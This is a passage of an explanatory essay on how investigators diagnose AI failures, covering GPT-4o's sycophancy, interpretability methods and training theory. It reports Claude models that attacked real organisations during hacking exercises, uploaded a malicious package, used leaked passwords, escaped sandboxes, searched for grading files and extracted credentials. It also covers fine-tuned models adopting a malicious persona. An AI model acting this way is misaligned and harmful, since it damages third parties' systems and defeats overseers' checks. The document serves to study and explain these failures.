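where $w$ is the weight on the main signal. Suppose, with invented scores, that a frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With $w = 0.8$, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With $w = 0.6$, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The preference flips when $w$ drops below two-thirds, so several small changes could each look harmless and still push training past that point together.

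Going back to the old version confirmed that something in the update was responsible for the flattery, but didn't show which part. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change, including those to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, "may have played a part". To separate the effects of just these three and find out how they interact, it would have to train and compare eight models, one for each combination, and it reports no such experiment. It also doesn't describe what changed inside the network. OpenAI could stop the flattery without knowing any of this because it still had a version that behaved better.

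### Claude in other people's systems

The most thorough of these investigations began with a wrong diagnosis. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a practice target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was a simulation.

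Anthropic revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also adds a fourth incident. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on.

In the worst case, a model called Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic showed each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received, in isolation, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged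 a sign that the systems were real in only about 1 percent of its steps. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, so something earlier in the run must have affected how it interpreted it.

Anthropic then edited the records and resampled. It did the same for Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

| Model and change to the record | Runs that continued towards the target |
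|---|---|
| Mythos 5, no change | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, hints that the internet was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, a plain statement that the host was real | 0% by the same route |
| Opus 4.7, no change | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, a record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, a notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, an instruction forbidding access | 0% |

The hints raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead just as often. Its stated belief in a simulation was therefore a poor explanation of its conduct, which is the best evidence against the July diagnosis. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, and its conduct depended on whether it had permission. A developer who read only the two records might have tried the same fix for both models.

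Another experiment tested whether Mythos 5 was carrying on simply because it had already started. Without a reminder to stay within the exercise, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

Resampling also showed that a third model, used only for internal research, was less likely to stop its attack than its original run suggested. In that run, it stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In replays of up to ten actions from that point, it stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

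Anthropic examined the networks' activations with two tools. One turns activations into written descriptions, and the other compares them with the activations that usually precede a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these the written description contained a sign that the surroundings were real. But the description tool can produce false details, and Anthropic considers the results only weakly suggestive. The judgement of recklessness is based mainly on the models' actions and on the resampling.

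Anthropic also looked for a cause in training and found no single one. Milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to about 2 percent later, so training did not seem to be rewarding them. A more promising explanation was that the released version had not been trained on exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting this and stopping. Anthropic had trained another version with these exercises, but its staff found the released version more usable.

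To test the effect of such exercises, Anthropic trained a new branch from an earlier checkpoint with a broader set of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the average score was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the new branch. This shows that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but not where that reasoning came from.

Investigators can learn as much by adding a suspected cause as by removing one. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of another model, Opus 4.8, on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simulation of an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, this version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Training that rewards cheating can therefore produce this kind of conduct, but this result does not prove that it did so in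 Mythos 5.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company whose models failed. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the same incidents with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

### Fixing a failure without explaining it

These investigators found the faulty rule or line when the fault was in conventional code. For faults in learned behaviour, they found a change in training, an input that affected the behaviour, or just a good description of it. None of them found a faulty part of a network the way a laboratory finds a cracked lug. Transluce came closer when it investigated an error in comparing 9.11 and 9.9, but that failure was much simpler.

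An intervention compares a model's inputs with its outputs. The notice forbidding access caused Opus 4.7 to be less likely to attack, but the model might have been tracking who had given it permission, or it might only have been reacting to words that usually accompany refusals. Either process would produce the same figures in the table. The two would lead to different behaviour on a site that belonged to somebody else and had no notice, so the figures are a poor guide to that case.

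Some repairs work whichever explanation is right. OpenAI could return to a version of GPT-4o that people had already used. Uber's engineers made the car keep an object's history even when its label changed, so a wrong label would do less harm, whatever had caused it. After TWA 800, the FAA similarly required less flammable fuel tanks without knowing what had made the spark.

A repair that consists of new training is harder to judge, because the developer has to find out how far the improvement extends. Anthropic tested its models on simulated tasks that they could not complete without breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 percent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. In simulated hacking exercises, however, Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in 33 percent of runs, down from 82 percent for Mythos 5. An older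 model, Sonnet 4.6, tried to break out of the sandbox most often, in 70 percent of runs, but did something severely harmful in only 27 percent of the hacking exercises. A lower rate of one kind of misconduct evidently does not guarantee a lower rate of the other, and without knowing what produces them, Anthropic has to test for each separately.

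## What interpretability can say about the parts of a network

A laboratory that receives a broken aircraft joint already knows that the joint consists of two lugs, a bearing and a bolt. Anthropic had no such list of parts for Mythos 5. Its staff could measure how often the model attacked real systems, but they couldn't say which part had gone wrong without first knowing what the parts were. Mechanistic interpretability starts with the problem of identifying those parts.

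### Why neurons make poor parts

Neurons, the network's individual units, are the obvious candidates for its parts. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose a network has only two numbers, which may be negative, to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart:

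- Texas: (1, 0)
- sarcasm: (−0.5, 0.87)
- chemistry: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction stands for one concept, but neither number does, because both numbers change for more than one concept. Researchers call this superposition. It works only when few concepts are present at once. If all three are present, their directions add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. A real network has thousands of numbers in each layer, which leaves room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

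### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing the concepts in advance. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, on a large collection of activations from the model. For each list of activations $x$ it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list $f$ is usually much longer than $x$, and each entry gives the strength of one candidate feature. The columns of $W_d$ are the features' directions, and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ by adding those directions together. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to make this sum small:

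$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. In the example above, the activations (−1, 1.73) are sarcasm at strength 2. An autoencoder could also rebuild them from one unit of "left" and 1.73 units of "up". Both reconstructions are accurate, but the strengths total 2 for sarcasm alone and 2.73 for "left" and "up" together, so the penalty favours the sarcasm direction.

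*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a public set of these autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They supply about 16,000 candidate features at each of 26 layers, with roughly 100 active at a time. The features come without names, so a researcher or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label such as "Texas". The label is a hypothesis and can be wrong.

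### From features to a circuit

A list of active features doesn't explain an answer, because it leaves out how the features affect each other. Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one case they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. To find out how, they built an attribution graph:

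1. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, with 30 million features in all. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the neurons will output instead of rebuilding its own input.
2. They ran the prompt and added an error term wherever the substitute's numbers differed from the model's. They also copied the model's attention patterns, which set how much it draws on each earlier word.
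3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
4. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

In the circuit that remained, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote the word "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly, so the model was using both two-step reasoning and a remembered association.

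The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. The model answered Sacramento when they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland.

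The swap is better evidence than the suppression because almost any damage to a network can spoil an answer, but predicting which wrong answer will replace it requires a roughly correct account of the mechanism. Some swaps needed a much stronger intervention than others, mainly when the replacement was not an American state. Part of the agreement between prediction and result was also automatic, because the method holds the earlier layers at chosen values, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

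### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have explained a few very small networks much more fully. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied one that performs modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 plus 5 is 3. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 plus 50 is 37. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

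The network learned to represent numbers as angles, although the examples contained no geometry. It uses five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, where $k$ is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the input goes from 0 to 113. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, it computes the sum of $a$ and $b$ as follows.

Its opening layer turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The middle layers combine these using identities from school trigonometry. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ and $\varphi$ is the angle for $b$, one of them is

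$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

The final layer scores every possible answer $c$ by adding up $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

For 100 plus 50, the scores of three possible answers come out like this if all five frequencies have equal weight:

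| Answer | Score from frequency 14 alone | Score from all five |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14 alone, 45 almost ties with the correct answer, 37. The two numbers are 8 steps apart, and 8 × 14 = 112 is only one short of 113, so the angle almost returns to its starting point. The other frequencies do not line up there, and adding them makes 37 the clear winner.

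Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing or replacing parts of the calculation. The network's error grew much larger when they removed any of the five frequencies from its output, and fell by 70 percent when they kept only those five. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle with trigonometric formulas raised the error by 3 percent and caused no additional wrong answers. When they instead removed the ten directions for these sines and cosines from the neurons' output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

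For this network, investigators can say what most of the parts do and what will happen if one fails. Working this out took a great deal of manual effort, even though the network had only one task and one circuit. The explanation also does not apply to every network that learns the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts a later finding by Zhong and colleagues that networks learn modular addition in one of two ways, which they named "Clock" and "Pizza". An investigator with a faulty adding network would have to find out which method it used before looking for the fault.

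### Why a model invents facts

Language models sometimes make things up, particularly about obscure subjects. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport a named person plays. The model answered basketball for Michael Jordan, but for Michael Batkin, a name chosen to be unfamiliar, it replied that it could not find a record of him.

The graphs suggested that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks the assistant something, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A well-known name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model picked a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model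 sometimes gave uncertain replies.

This suggests how the model could answer wrongly when it recognises a name but has learned little about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active. Apparently, the model recognised his name and so did not decline, although it had learned none of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, it declined to answer.

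This diagnosis is good compared with those of the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, because it identifies a mechanism and predicts the effects of interfering with it. However, activating the "unknown name" features did not by itself make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

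Their medical cases gave similarly mixed results. In one, the researchers gave the model the symptoms of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and had it suggest another symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. In another case, the model sensibly asked a tired, breathless man about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing possible diagnoses or had arrived at the question some other way.

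The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes. An investigator cannot choose which failures to investigate, so this success rate matters more than the quality of the best examples.

### Bad advice and a villainous character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to finding a root cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o gives malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code after it is fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) on code with security holes. They named this emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, using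 6,000 examples for each. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Prior safety training did not explain this, because a version of GPT-4o without any was just as susceptible to bad examples. To look for the cause inside the model, Wang and colleagues:

1. trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer;
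2. ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen;
3. amplified each of the top 1,000 in the original model to see which ones caused misconduct;
4. kept the ten with the strongest effect and read the texts that activated them.

To amplify a feature, they changed the activations at every token according to

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d$$

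where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature. They kept $\alpha$ small enough that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several other features respond to sarcasm. Amplifying the toxic persona made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious responses, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehavior.

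The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so training strengthens that character, and the model adopts the rest of its behaviour too. Separate evidence fits this account. When the researchers rewarded a different model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

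They then tried to repair the model trained on insecure code. Retraining it on at most 200 examples of secure code reduced its misconduct to about 0.1 percent. Any engineer might have tried this without knowing about personas, so its success is weak evidence for the diagnosis. Retraining on correct health advice was a better test. If a general character had caused the misconduct, good examples from an unrelated subject should also reduce it, and they did, to 0.5 percent. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The unrelated examples had apparently suppressed the character without undoing everything the model had learned from the insecure code.

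Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, they could reproduce it at will, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. The ten features do not account for all the differences between models. Each bad dataset produced a different mix of misbehaviour, and no mix matched the effect of a single feature.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four other models with public weights. Amplifying single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 percent of answers, and suppressing them brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from a public training collection for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training a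 model without such documents would test more directly whether they cause the features, but it would be much more expensive.

### What the features leave out

These results depend on the features being a fair description of the network. The error terms in Anthropic's graphs are activity that nobody can interpret, and a mechanism could be hidden in them. The method also cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, because it copies the attention patterns.

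A small error does not guarantee the right features either. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 cannot tell whether they were 7 and 3 or 6 and 4. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on artificial data built from features they had chosen. Three of four leading autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. Nobody knows the true features of real networks, so nobody can check whether autoencoders recover them better or worse than they did in the artificial data.

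The features also depend on choices the researcher makes, whereas a lug is the same part whichever laboratory examines it. A small autoencoder might have one feature for Texas, while a larger one splits it into several. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responded specifically to law and government there. Nothing in the training objective makes one level of detail the correct one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites two papers whose titles state the problem, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* and *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*.

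Features could be somewhat arbitrary and still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how useful they are for detecting harmful requests to a Gemma model. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool. A probe multiplies each activation by a fitted number, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Researchers fit it on examples already labelled harmful or harmless.

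They used about 4,000 requests for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are tricks to get round a model's safety training, and the test set used different tricks. The probe was almost perfect on both sets. The best single feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together did fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on the test requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of this gap. A probe that used the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one that used the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

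After these and other disappointing results, the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. It still found the features helpful for spotting flaws in its data, such as formatting differences that revealed which requests were harmful. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods.

The negative results are compatible with OpenAI's success because the two teams had different tasks. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Wang and colleagues did not know that a villainous character was involved until they ranked the features. A tool that suggests explanations can be useful to an investigator even if it is a poor detector, provided the investigator can test the suggestions with other experiments.

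### Use on real models in 2026

Anthropic has since used these tools on models before and after release. In April 2026 it assessed Claude Mythos Preview partly by monitoring features related to cheating, deception and unsafe behaviour during training. Staff reviewed records in which one of these features was unusually active. In one record, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model searched a computer for the files that would be used to grade its work.

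In another case, the model needed a password-like credential to finish a coding task and tried to extract one from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. When researchers suppressed it, the model searched for credentials less often and did the task by ordinary means. But amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic thinks that such a feature represents both the forbidden action and the fact that it is wrong. High activity can therefore mean that a model is about to misbehave or about to stop.

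The tool that turned Mythos 5's activations into written descriptions uses two copies of a model. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, one copy writes a description of some activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. This method avoids a fixed list of features, but copies trained together can pass on information through text that is partly untrue. For example, one description mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the original text.

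Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude that it had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the tool identified the motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent using other tools. The tool's descriptions also helped researchers find the training data behind a real fault, which made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

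The tools contributed less to the investigation of the hacking incidents. When Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared in its activations at 11.6 percent of positions, against 8.2 percent in comparable text. Among 2,430 later answers in which the model called its actions harmless, one tool's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation in 103. But the model was writing an argument for carrying on in those answers, so the tool may simply have described the text. Anthropic still trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than these tools, even though the written reasoning misled it in July.

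### How much of a theory of parts this is

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model can go wrong. Interpretability research has found some, such as a half-recognised name switching off the model's default refusal, or bad examples strengthening a villainous character. But unless investigators have some reason to believe that the list of known mechanisms is nearly complete, they cannot identify one by ruling out the others, as a metals laboratory can.

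Interpretability is best at linking mechanisms to traces. In OpenAI's main comparison, the change in the toxic persona feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every well-behaved one. The link is weaker in ordinary use, because a feature can also become active when a model only reads about a subject or writes fiction about it. Anthropic had to filter out such cases before its staff could review the rest.

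Interpretability provides almost no constants that carry over from one network to another. Researchers train a separate autoencoder for each model, and Anthropic found that a feature's effect often changed even during later training of a single model. The analysts of blade 23 also had to fit a new curve to their crack, but they could rely on a tested rule that one striation generally meant one flight. Network investigators have no such rule for how much misconduct to expect from a given rise in a feature. However, results from four public models suggest that the kinds of feature carry over.

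Prediction has worked in a few cases. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the tests detected any misconduct. Misconduct appeared at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code, so the feature gave an early warning but didn't predict when misconduct would start. A clean result is much less informative. Lindsey and colleagues write that using their method and finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

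Even a nearly complete account of a finished network may not predict how training will change it. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the clock method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Its performance on new sums stayed poor during that time and suddenly improved only afterwards. The researchers could follow the hidden progress by measuring how well the network did with its five frequencies alone, but they knew which frequencies to use only because they had already analysed the finished network. They could not calculate in advance when the improvement would come.

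## What the theory of training predicts

Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a theory of how training changes a network is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, and it is meant to predict measurable quantities, such as a network's average error, from how the network is built and trained. They do not expect it to follow individual weights.

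They are optimistic because engineers know the rule that updates the weights and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that billions of weights affect each other. Apart from the similarity of representations across networks, their evidence consists of simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, calculations for infinitely large networks, empirical laws, and rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the step size in the update rule.

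### Strong patterns before weak ones

A deep linear network lacks the step that turns negative sums into zero. With two layers of weights, it multiplies its input by one table of numbers and then by another. A single layer could compute anything this network can, but it would learn differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how such a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose.

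Suppose that all four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this table of facts into separate patterns. Each pattern has a strength $s$, which is larger the more of the table it accounts for. If the weights start out small, so that every pattern begins at a tiny strength $\varepsilon$, the network learns a pattern in a time of about

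$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\tau$ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives:

| Pattern | Strength | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 3.0 τ |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 4.3 τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1.00 | 6.9 τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1.00 | 6.9 τ |

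The network therefore learns broad distinctions before fine ones. Each pattern's strength stays close to zero for a while and then rises quickly. In a single-layer network, all four patterns would approach their final strength at the same pace, so the order comes from the second layer.

In this small case, the theory predicts a particular mistake. Partway through training, the network has largely learned that the canary and the salmon are both animals but can barely tell them apart, so it assigns the salmon some of the canary's abilities. With the numbers above, its score for "a salmon can fly" climbs from almost zero to about 0.38, where 1 means yes, and then falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to the false beliefs that children temporarily hold.

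The solution assumes small starting weights, slow learning and uncorrelated inputs. In an earlier simulation, a network with ordinary, nonlinear units learned in the same order, separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general theory yet for networks that are nonlinear both in their inputs and in how their weights change, and language models are of that kind.

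### Carrying a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one

Training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high and wastes time if it is too low. Trying many values on a huge model takes too much compute, so developers would like to find the best one on a smaller version. But the best value usually changes with the network's width, the number of units in each layer.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a unit has $n$ inputs, each about 1. If one training step moves every weight by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the unit's sum, the sum changes by $\eta n$. With $\eta = 0.001$, that is 0.1 in a layer of 100 units and 10 in a layer of 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by the width keeps the change the same at every width. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token instead of summing across the width, so its learning rate should stay as it is.

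Mathematicians have derived such rules for every layer by analyzing networks as their width goes to infinity. Under some rules, a very wide network's internal activations hardly move from their random starting values, so it learns no new features. The set of rules that keeps features changing is called maximal update parameterization, or µP. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced the method of tuning a narrow µP network and copying its settings to a wide one. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that settings copied from a model with 40 million weights worked for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, and that the search for them took only 7 percent as much computation as the full training run. Imbue's *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that developers now use µP for production-scale language models, though Imbue employs Simon and funds this kind of research.

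The rules carry over less well when something other than width changes. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a 12-layer image network and used µP to transfer its learning rate to larger networks. The transfer worked at the same depth, but a much deeper network learned poorly, apparently because the steps were too large. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best learning rate carried over between widths but fell as training runs got longer, so run length needed a separate rule.

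It is also unclear why µP works as well as it does. The derivation assumes enormously wide layers and a limited number of training steps, while real networks train for far more steps than they have units in a layer. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, identified four differences between µP and a standard set-up and tested all 16 combinations. The mathematics had led engineers to a good rule, but nearly all of its benefit in these tests came from the embedding layer's higher learning rate. When they raised that rate in the standard set-up, settings transferred about as well as under µP, and when they lowered it in µP, training became unstable.

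### Scaling laws and the Paris law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for a network's average error. A common form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $L$ is the loss on new text, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct next token, averaged over all the tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict every next word. $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly the loss falls with a larger network, and $B$ and $\beta$ how quickly it falls with more data.

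In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred language models and got $E = 1.69$, $A = 406$, $B = 411$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights that DeepMind had already trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly as much computing. DeepMind trained that model, called Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher.

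The constants are less certain than the prediction. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's data and got a $B$ about five times as large and a $\beta$ of 0.37, although the refitted formula still predicts that Chinchilla does better. No one can yet reliably calculate the exponents from the training data and the network's design. Simon and colleagues list several possible explanations for the exponents and regard the question as open.

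Scaling laws and the Paris law are both power laws fitted to measurements, and both are safest to use within the range of those measurements. The Paris law's constants depend on the alloy, and a scaling law's depend on the family of models and the kind of data.

The difference is in what they predict. The Paris law gives the growth of a particular crack in a particular part, if the engineer knows the stress at its tip. A scaling law gives an average over an enormous number of predictions. Suppose a model usually gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, but at one place in a million, where the text states the safe dose of a drug, it gives the correct token only 0.001. That mistake raises the loss by

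$$\frac{\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.001}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000006$$

which would disappear in the rounding. Two models can have the same loss and be wrong about different things, so the law can tell a developer how good the next model will be on average but not which answers it will get wrong.

### The stability threshold

The most precise prediction in the field takes only a few lines of algebra. Imagine one weight $x$ whose loss has the shape of a smooth valley, $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the valley curves. The slope at $x$ is $\lambda x$, so one step of training gives

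$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\lambda x = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x$$

Each step multiplies $x$ by the same factor, $1-\eta\lambda$. The weight settles at the bottom of the valley only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda < 2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. If the curvature is 150, the factor is −0.5, and each step moves the weight to the other side of the valley, half as far from the bottom. If the curvature is 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times as far from the bottom as when it started.

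A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and researchers call the largest its sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a small image classifier on 5,000 pictures at a learning rate of 0.01, using all the pictures at every step (full-batch training). The sharpness rose steadily to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped.

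The loss soon began to fall again, unevenly, whereas in a perfect valley the swings would have kept growing. In general, the sharpness hovers at the threshold or just above it. In another run, the researchers let the sharpness reach a threshold of 200, then lowered the learning rate, which raised the threshold to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped at 300.

Researchers have since explained why training does not diverge. Because the loss is not a perfect valley, large swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Calculations based on this idea closely match the path of the weights in full-batch experiments. The rise in sharpness is harder to explain, and Simon and colleagues, including Cohen, know of no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

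Developers almost never use full-batch training, because it is too slow. They calculate each step from a small random batch, and then the sharpness does not settle at $2/\eta$, although the learning rate still influences it. Developers also generally train large language models with a more complicated update rule called Adam, or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients (the slopes of the loss) and rescales the step for each weight separately. With the usual setting for that average, the threshold becomes $38/\eta$ for a version of the sharpness that accounts for the rescaling.

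In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues found a low-compute way to check for this in large models. They take the step that training is about to make, try longer and shorter versions of it, and find the shortest one that would raise the loss, usually in five or six trials. Using saved copies of a language model with 7 billion weights, they found that curvature kept rising during training, as it does in small networks.

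### Diagnosing a failed training run

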